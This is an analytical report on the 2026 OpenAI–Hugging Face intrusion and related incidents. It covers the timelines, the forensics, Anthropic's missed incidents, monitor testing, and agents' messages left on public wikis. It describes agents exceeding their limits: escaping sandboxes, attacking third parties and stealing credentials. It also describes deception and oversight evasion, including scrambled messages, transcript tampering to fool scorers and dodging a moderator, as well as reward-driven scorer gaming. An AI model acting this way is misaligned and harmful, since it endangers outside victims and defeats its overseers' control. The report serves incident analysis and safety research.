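Hugging Face's own statements support the last two, and the main failure was in escalation. In its disclosure, the company says of its monitoring that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise", so the monitoring did connect the signals. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that serious signals page somebody "any day of the week", which it would hardly have needed to do if alerts had already been reaching people on Saturdays.

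SANS may still be right about the early probes. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, says it had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", with the successful attempts hidden among the failed ones. Each event could have been too weak to justify waking somebody, even though together they were serious enough to do so. Even noze, which blames correlation, reports that nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have.

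A rule that pages people about serious alerts would not have helped on its own if the system marked the combined alert as minor. Hugging Face also has to rate severity correctly, which is partly a detection problem. Lowering the threshold for paging would bring back the false alarms, and staff would now be paged about them at night.

It is also unclear how much time a page would have saved, because the disclosure doesn't say when the system connected the signals. If it did so at 19:53 on Saturday, when the agents controlled a whole server, a responder would have had 2 hours and 50 minutes before the agents obtained administrator rights across the clusters. That is probably enough time to disconnect a few workers. If it took until Sunday morning, a page would have come too late to prevent the wider access, but it could still have kept the agents out of the source code on Monday.

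Prompt paging might not have been enough either, because a responder at Hugging Face could have looked into the alert and failed to recognise how serious it was, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

### Two sets of dates

The two companies describe the intrusion as lasting for different lengths of time, and most of the difference comes from where each starts counting.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face's record | OpenAI's record |
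| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing recovered | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 | First recovered action, 02:28 UTC; 3,779 actions that day | Agents start using the Organization 1 account |
| 10 | 1,135 actions, mostly reconnaissance | An agent finds 14 exposed tokens |
| 11 | 7,677 actions; administrator rights at 22:43 UTC | First secrets disclosed and first commands run on Hugging Face's servers |
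| 12 | 3,892 actions, mostly inside the network | Agents copy private data |
| 13 | 1,130 actions; last one at 14:14 UTC | Agents alter a private source repository |
| 16 | Public disclosure | – |
| 17 | – | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 20 | Confirms it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 | – | Public disclosure |

The four and a half days Hugging Face reports include the time the agents spent at Modal's customer before they accessed Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's "weekend" refers to the movement between clusters, and the 13 hours are the fastest part of that movement. The date TechTrenches gives for containment, 16 July, is the day of the disclosure. The agents' recorded activity had ended three days earlier, although cleanup may well have taken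 longer.

The accounts also roughly agree on timing where they describe the same step. OpenAI says an agent read the powerful system credential shortly before midnight on 11 July and used it around midnight, while Hugging Face's record puts the administrator access at 22:43 UTC. A gap of about an hour is not surprising in a reconstruction from two sets of logs. The accounts describe the access differently, and OpenAI calls this particular use of the credential read-only.

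The agents' activity was uneven across days, with 44% of all actions on Saturday, nearly twice the daily average. Even then, they took only about five actions a minute, and many of those took place on the agents' own base and never reached Hugging Face.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, the two companies found that they had been investigating the same files, each from its own side. Hugging Face had come across the Organization 1 account and the hostname of the OpenAI server through which the agents had reached the internet. The hostname looks in hindsight like a sign of where the agents came from, but at the time it could just as easily have belonged to another victim, because the agents had been using other people's systems throughout.

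### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

The responders' best evidence came from the agents' base at Modal's customer. Hugging Face retrieved some of the base's logs and matched the commands in them with records from its own dataset workers and API. It grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each. With only its own logs, Hugging Face might have known that a worker had sent an odd request, but not which command had caused it or what the agent did with the response.

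Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A simple search of the logs for secrets found only a quarter of those that the responders recovered after working out the key and unscrambling the messages.

If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, three quarters of the stolen ones could have kept working. By 16 July it had started replacing its secrets more broadly as a precaution, which is sensible when a search may have missed some.

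The company used language models for most of this work, and says they did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

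Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. The press, including Fortune (2026), mostly presented this as a case of American safeguards hindering the defence. That is fair, but a provider cannot easily tell a responder from an attacker who wants help with the same code. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The logs also contained live credentials, and sending them to another company would have given them one more place to leak from. This would have been a reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had worked. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model before they need it. That is a burden for a small platform, which has to pay for hardware that can run a large model and have someone who knows how to use it under pressure.

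The logs also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS describes records polluted with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face says it had to separate real damage from decoy activity. A language model could easily mistake an agent's claim that it had stolen something for evidence of the theft. The main protection against this is checking the agents' logs against the platform's own records, which works only where the platform kept them.

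### How far one breach can be trusted as a guide

Few intrusions by AI agents have a public record this detailed. It shows that agents can get from users' exposed tokens to administrator rights within a weekend, mostly by exploiting ordinary mistakes, at a company with an AI-based monitoring system and a capable security team. Hugging Face says that a human attacker could have found the same flaws. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company attributes the difference between agents and human attackers to how many paths an agent can test and how quickly it replaces the ones that fail.

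According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so agreement between the two companies' reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. HiddenLayer's files provide an outside check, but they cover only about eight and a half of roughly 108 hours. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings, but paid for the work.

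The findings about damage also have limits. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the security challenges, and noze reports that network records rule out bulk copying from one internal database. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left.

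noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code, but OpenAI says that its agents altered a private repository and that the branch was later deleted. Both can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards. OpenAI also says that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. These belonged to Hugging Face, so a count of customer datasets leaves them out.

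The agents were unusual too. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public models, and it had trained the main model, which was experimental, to be persistent. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and had little use for the rest of the site once they had found the relevant datasets. A criminal with the same access might have targeted customers' models or tampered with published software, and would have had more reason to avoid detection.

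According to OpenAI, its agents had carried out a smaller operation on Hugging Face on 26 May. They found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository and set up a small web proxy (a program that passes on requests to other sites) on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention it. The May activity was far closer to ordinary use of the platform than anything the agents did in July, so the few days Hugging Face took to catch the July intrusion are a poor guide to how long it would take to notice something this small.

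## What the AI developers' own records show

OpenAI was in a better position than Hugging Face to notice the small operation of 26 May, because it keeps transcripts of its agents' work. According to OpenAI, around that time an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and several cases of agents accessing the internet without permission. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another nine days to find out.

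A developer can be late because it didn't record the activity, because staff didn't recognise how serious it was, because they didn't escalate it to somebody who could act, or because they couldn't attribute it to particular agents or connect it with a particular victim. OpenAI recorded nearly everything, so its delays came mostly from the other three causes.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

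The agents' messages went through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply agents with software packages. On 12 May an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. Agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May agents had also learned to get around the block on internet access by making Artifactory fetch web pages for them.

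The team that saw some of this in late May evidently knew that the internet access broke the rules. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know that the message board existed. The main failure in May was therefore in escalating what the team had seen.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which ones respond. Staff quickly and correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to reach other systems. But the on-call staff failed to recognise what the activity meant, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, and hackers ordinarily use port sweeps.

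The agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before the alert and kept them for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with plugins that could run commands. Staff took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

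Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used a different flaw in Artifactory to get back onto the public internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The staff had recognised that a program was compromised and repaired it well, but they did not realise that the agents would look for another way out, although colleagues had seen the earlier message board in late May and again on 27 June.

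OpenAI's account mentions no further alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the security tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts. Hugging Face had cut off the agents six days earlier and had already announced the intrusion. Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, unrelated to Hugging Face, triggered the alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services, including credentials for the same security tool's sensors.

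The next day, stolen credentials that both companies had found revealed the link with Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, OpenAI already had transcripts in which its agents described the attack. Searching its transcripts for Hugging Face's web address would have found them, but would also have returned a lot of ordinary work, and nobody seems to have suspected OpenAI's agents at that point.

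| Date | What OpenAI had | What it did | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team's sighting of the message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident did not know of the board | Escalation |
| 27 June | A port-sweep alert, traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | Recognition |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents controlled Artifactory | Repaired it and resumed evaluations on 7 July | Recognition, after poor escalation |
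| 8–13 July | Transcripts of the attack as it happened | Ran no monitor on them | Recognition |
| 17–20 July | Hugging Face's disclosure and, from 19 July, an alert | Connected the two through matching credentials | Attribution |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks like the worst mistake, since staff already had the right evaluation. But stopping that run would probably not have prevented the July intrusion by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and got out through a different flaw. Stopping it would have helped mainly if it had led OpenAI to investigate why agents kept doing this.

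The late May sighting may have mattered more. OpenAI trained the main model behind the intrusion during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. The company's later review found that the model's serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run, and that training had rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment to complete a task. Following up the sighting in May could have interrupted this training, whereas by July the model was finished.

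OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. The technical report says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement gave no indication that there had been earlier ones.

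All three alerts came from conventional monitoring, which detected a port sweep, an outage and some odd requests. A company that didn't develop AI could have received the same alerts. The transcripts, which give a developer its advantage over a platform, did not help trigger any of them.

### What METR and Redwood found in the transcripts

METR's two investigators and their contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. Their task was to establish which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid anything. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some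 depth. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many identified the attack as outside their task.

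The transcripts also show that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face had thought they were after the test's solutions, but METR found that within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as correct answers. They believed, however, that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents had no need to break into anything.

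Reading one transcript at a time would have made the operation look smaller than it was, because one agent might only build a tool or pass on a request. METR had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them to see how the work fitted together. A platform has much the same problem when activity is spread across many accounts.

The folder that held the board contained about 20 million entries by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of them belonged to messages and files, and on a first inspection METR thought that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of Artifactory. OpenAI could probably have noticed that something was wrong by counting new entries, without reading any agent's reasoning, though it would have needed a reason to count them.

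OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope of METR's report, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for the history of the alerts. OpenAI does not say whether the findings CrowdStrike validated include the decisions of OpenAI's on-call staff.

OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting choices.

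The records were fairly complete. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and recorded a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, partly because the agents' virtual machines had reset. They also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. These gaps are small and don't explain why OpenAI was late.

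More worryingly, some agents tampered with the record by replacing part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

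Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so METR left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These reviewers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description, the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

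### How Anthropic missed a fourth incident

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. It announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. All three happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, and the prompts included the incorrect statement that there was no internet access.

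In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

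In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now affirm that these incidents were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first review had left out. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January 2026, taken further credentials and read one person's private information. The incident went undetected for about seven months.

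Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent's search to get through the material quickly, and that the search missed this set. No reviewer therefore had the chance to assess the January run. The figure of 141,006 measures only how much Anthropic examined. To work out how much it should have examined, Anthropic needed to know which runs could reach the internet, and it evidently had no reliable list of those. The prompts wouldn't have helped identify them, since they all said that there was no access.

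Anthropic's second search covered a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, leaving 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search needed two stages because real cases are rare. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. A reviewer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would raise about 480 false alarms across the whole collection, or nearly 70 for each real run. The first stage, which takes less compute, reduces the number of transcripts that the reviewer can wrongly flag. But a transcript without the expected signs never reaches the reviewer, however bad its contents are.

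Finding the four known incidents again is a reasonable but fairly easy test of the search, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be to plant invented incidents of other kinds and count how many it finds.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

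### Reviewing agents while they work

Searching old transcripts finds unauthorised activity only after it has happened, so developers also review agents' actions as they work. One way is to have a second model check each tool call (a command or request from the agent) before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode does this for every action that no rule already allows. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the program prompts the user to decide what to do. OpenAI's auto-review checks calls that need elevated permissions, then either blocks the risky ones or prompts the user.

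Developers can also use chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts. A monitoring model reads this reasoning along with the agent's actions, either during the work or afterwards, and alerts staff to signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The reasoning can reveal the purpose of a request that looks valid. One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Hugging Face would have seen only the token. However, models don't always write down everything that influences their actions, so a monitor that relies on their reasoning can miss unauthorised activity.

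Before July, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the intrusion. It had removed the usual safeguards from those evaluations to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, but not to go without a monitor that only reads and reports, because such a monitor doesn't change what the agent can do.

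A better objection is that a monitor looking for hacking will find it everywhere in a hacking test. Anthropic says it doesn't use auto mode or its cyberattack filters in these evaluations because they flag too much. A useful monitor would have to distinguish an attack on the test's target from an attack on somebody else, and Claude itself got that distinction wrong.

Anthropic tested how its existing tools would have handled the first three incidents. The offline monitor in the table reads transcripts after the fact.

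| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

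The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5, the worst of the three, because it relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and so concluded that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the prompts, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. METR's reviewers had a similar weakness.

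The internal research model gave the opposite result, because the monitor flagged activity only when it had the reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents. This would cost more and raise more false alarms, and three incidents are not much to base a design on, but it still seems better than choosing one version.

High percentages in the auto mode column don't guarantee that the attack would have failed. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get around it, although the reviewer usually blocked that too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company after a refusal. Anthropic says that newer monitors, built to block attempts to escape from a test environment, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it gives no figures for them.

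OpenAI ran a similar test on the July intrusion and reports that auto-review, its own product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review would have flagged harmless actions. Without the false-alarm rate, the result is difficult to judge, because a reviewer that flagged every action would also catch all the dangerous ones.

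OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI says it improved its monitoring during the investigation to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the claim may partly rest on testing the monitors on the same case they were tuned for. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues more broadly that being able to detect misbehaviour in one transcript is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions of them. Anthropic's rescan partly supports him. It shows that a developer can search that many transcripts, but it took two stages and looked for incidents that were already over.

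A page would also have gone to people who might have decided to let the run continue, as their colleagues did on 27 June.

### Whether OpenAI would now act sooner

On 27 June, OpenAI staff confirmed that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. The most important change in OpenAI's new rules may be to how responders make that decision. Responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this rule had applied on 27 June, staff would have been expected to pause the activity once they confirmed it was real.

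A rule that stops research whenever staff are unsure works only if somebody rates the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is drafting criteria for severity, which include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The team saw both in late May. OpenAI also plans to decide in advance who must respond and who may stop a run. These changes address the failures to escalate fairly directly. But stopping whenever staff are unsure will delay research, and if severe alerts become common, staff will be under pressure to rate them lower.

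OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Responders then have 30 minutes to decide, so a pause would come about an hour after the finding, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

An agent can do a lot in an hour. On 11 July an agent uploaded its crafted dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and the server leaked its first secrets three minutes later. If a monitor had flagged the upload immediately and staff had taken the full hour to respond, they would have paused the run at 05:35. By then the agents had shared the stolen credentials on their message board. But they didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so a pause at 05:35 would have prevented most of the damage.

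That assumes staff can stop all of the agents involved. OpenAI began stopping evaluations on 19 July but didn't report the whole family of models shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy. It is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given kind at once, and others to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. The 30-minute figures are targets, and OpenAI's August documents contain no measurements of how quickly staff respond under the new rules.

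Faster monitoring at the developer also helps less with tests that other organisations run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access, reported what happened.

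## Traces that outside investigators found on public websites

People outside the AI companies can't search transcripts, but some of OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on websites that anyone can read. The largest known collection was on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. AI agents edited it about 17,000 times between 24 May and 2 July 2026.

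Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents, and published them on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They believe the agents that made the edits were separate from the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### How the researchers found DseWiki

OpenAI let the agents read the web but not write to it, and the agents got around this by using old wikis that accept edits through requests normally used only to read pages. The researchers seem to have guessed at a restriction like this. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the researchers asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which types of software an agent could write to under such a rule. Its answer included early wikis, and when asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki second.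 DseWiki appears to run a version of UseModWiki. DseWiki's edit history was public throughout, so anyone with the same idea could have found the messages in June.

News reports give different totals for the edits. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000. The researchers count about 18,000 posts across several wikis, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported more than 15,000 on DseWiki alone, which is compatible with 17,000 and may come from an earlier count. The true total is probably a little higher, because DseWiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters.

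The messages show why a shared board was useful to the agents. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up online. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes to answer the first question, waited about 43 minutes without seeing the second, and then had 65 seconds to answer it. Many agents received the same questions at different times, so an agent that had already seen the second question could post it, and a later agent could work on it for the whole wait.

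The agents compressed some of their data, but they wrote many of their messages in plain English, on pages with descriptive names, so that other agents could find and understand them quickly. This also made the messages easy for outsiders to recognise. The same search would have worked much less well on the messages from the July intrusion, which the agents had split up and scrambled.

### What the moderator saw

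DseWiki still had a moderator, who noticed the agents' posts long before the researchers did. The agents posted their first lists of links on 24 May, and the moderator cleaned them up on 2 June, so the moderator took at most nine days to notice them. The edit history doesn't record what the moderator thought was happening, but lists of links on a dormant wiki look like ordinary spam.

The activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. According to the Russian article *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), they created almost 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. They also replaced the main page with their own links and data nine times, and the moderator kept restoring it.

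On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning that gave the location of a backup page, whose name began with ZZZ so that the moderator would reach it last. Deleting the newest pages first would have been harder to dodge, but one person working by hand could not have kept up in any order. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* quotes Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts the wiki, as saying that its operator spent hours cleaning up.

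The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July, so the response lag was about 20 days, more than twice the detection lag. They probably stopped only because OpenAI intervened. The moderator had recognised the misuse early but had no way of knowing who could switch the agents off.

### How the researchers linked the agents to OpenAI

About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Such a name is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can edit an open wiki under any name.

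The network addresses are somewhat better evidence. About 98.5% of the edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily, as do many other companies. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for the tool its models use to open web pages. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June. This suggests that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, but one of OpenAI's customers could have been running them.

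Von Arx and colleagues give several reasons to think that OpenAI itself was running the agents. The questions looked like training or test exercises, and the researchers couldn't find them published anywhere. The agents used more than 3,700 different names over six weeks, and running that many would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. Some agents also tried to attack the wiki, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked at least one attempt if a customer had been using the model.

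The strongest evidence of whose agents they were is the record of who visited the wiki. From 21 June, people browsed the agents' pages from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing patterns were similar. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the visits began. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the agents could also have stopped because OpenAI discovered they were a customer's and cut them off, so the timing alone doesn't show whose they were.

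*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since publicly confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers had therefore identified the agents' owner correctly without seeing a transcript. But DseWiki made this unusually easy because it publishes its visitors' addresses. Most websites keep those private, so outsiders investigating them would not have had their best evidence.

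If the visitors were OpenAI staff, some people at the company knew by 21 June that agents were leaving messages on the public web. On-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue six days later, on 27 June.

### Whether the agents hacked the wiki

Before the researchers published, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been able to review. It said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in its report on that incident. Unnamed sources told Seetharaman and Satter that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false.

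OpenAI also disputed the word "hacking", which Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, had used for the agents' efforts to tamper with the website. Five days later, Reuters itself said the agents' use of various sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

Most of the agents' 17,000 edits to the wiki were spam rather than hacking, because a wiki lets strangers edit its pages, even if OpenAI had forbidden the agents to do so. But some agents tried to insert code that would run in visitors' browsers, and some tried to impersonate the wiki's administrators. Both are hacking attempts by any ordinary definition, whether or not they worked. A filter for malicious code might have blocked those insertions, but it would have let thousands of lists and messages through.

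### Other wikis, text-sharing sites and link counters

Volunteers began tracing other sites within hours after the researchers published, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, also found the traces of the May uploads to Hugging Face.

One of the volunteers, software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff, searched other sites for the codes, document numbers and links in the published edits, according to Inc. Russia. On a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, he found that agents had written a single US Securities and Exchange Commission web address in ten different forms. The same address appeared in the University of Toronto's link shortener. He connected a Polish text-sharing site with a games wiki because both contained links to the same two US budget documents. Nearly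 120 messages on the Polish site were about cancer statistics from Iowa, and most date from 16 June, the day activity on DseWiki jumped.

A single match of this kind is weak evidence that the same agents were involved, because many people might post a link to a government document. Several obscure matches on little-used sites within the same few weeks are much harder to explain any other way.

DeGraff's most worrying find was at Vanderbilt University, whose link shortener publishes a log of the visits to each link. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Their requests wrote queries for an FBI crime-statistics service into the log, along with somebody's access key for the service. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents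 had not broken into a private FBI database, but anyone who opened the page could see the key. DeGraff reported it to the FBI and the university without testing it.

Reuters reviewed six sets of findings. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously unreported sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and DeGraff counted at least 10. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the number was above 10. The lists overlap, so adding the counts would include some sites more than once. The overlap can't be used to estimate roughly how many sites the investigators missed, because that method requires independent searches and many of these started from the same DseWiki data.

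The number of sites is a poor measure of scale because it counts the chemistry wiki, with close to 30 edits, the same as DseWiki. OpenAI didn't say how many sites its agents had used. It said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, which could be true even if there were hundreds of small cases.

### Probes of public data services

Cable and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI research lab Transluce, found their evidence on urlquery.net. This security service opens a link in its own browser and records what happens, so people can check a suspicious page without visiting it. Agents used it to reach pages they couldn't open themselves, and many of the results were public. The team published about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

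The scans show that this activity began about two months earlier than previously known. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put its own program in a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique, and they dropped off the day the agents left DseWiki. The researchers are less sure that the simpler requests from November came from the same agents.

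A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. The table shows the five attempted hacks from the two investigations, with some details from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the agents did | Evidence that they were OpenAI's |
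| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | Sent seven probes for weaknesses after failing to get a photograph | No direct link |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics service | Sent 12 requests with attempted exploits | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DseWiki agents |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | Sent 899 requests, 13 of them with attack code | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
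| 17 June | US Department of Education | Sent more than 200,000 requests, including a crude attempt to get past a filter | More than 10,000 requests had a tag beginning with "oai" |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Probed its data service and downloaded a public file from a test server | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DseWiki agents |

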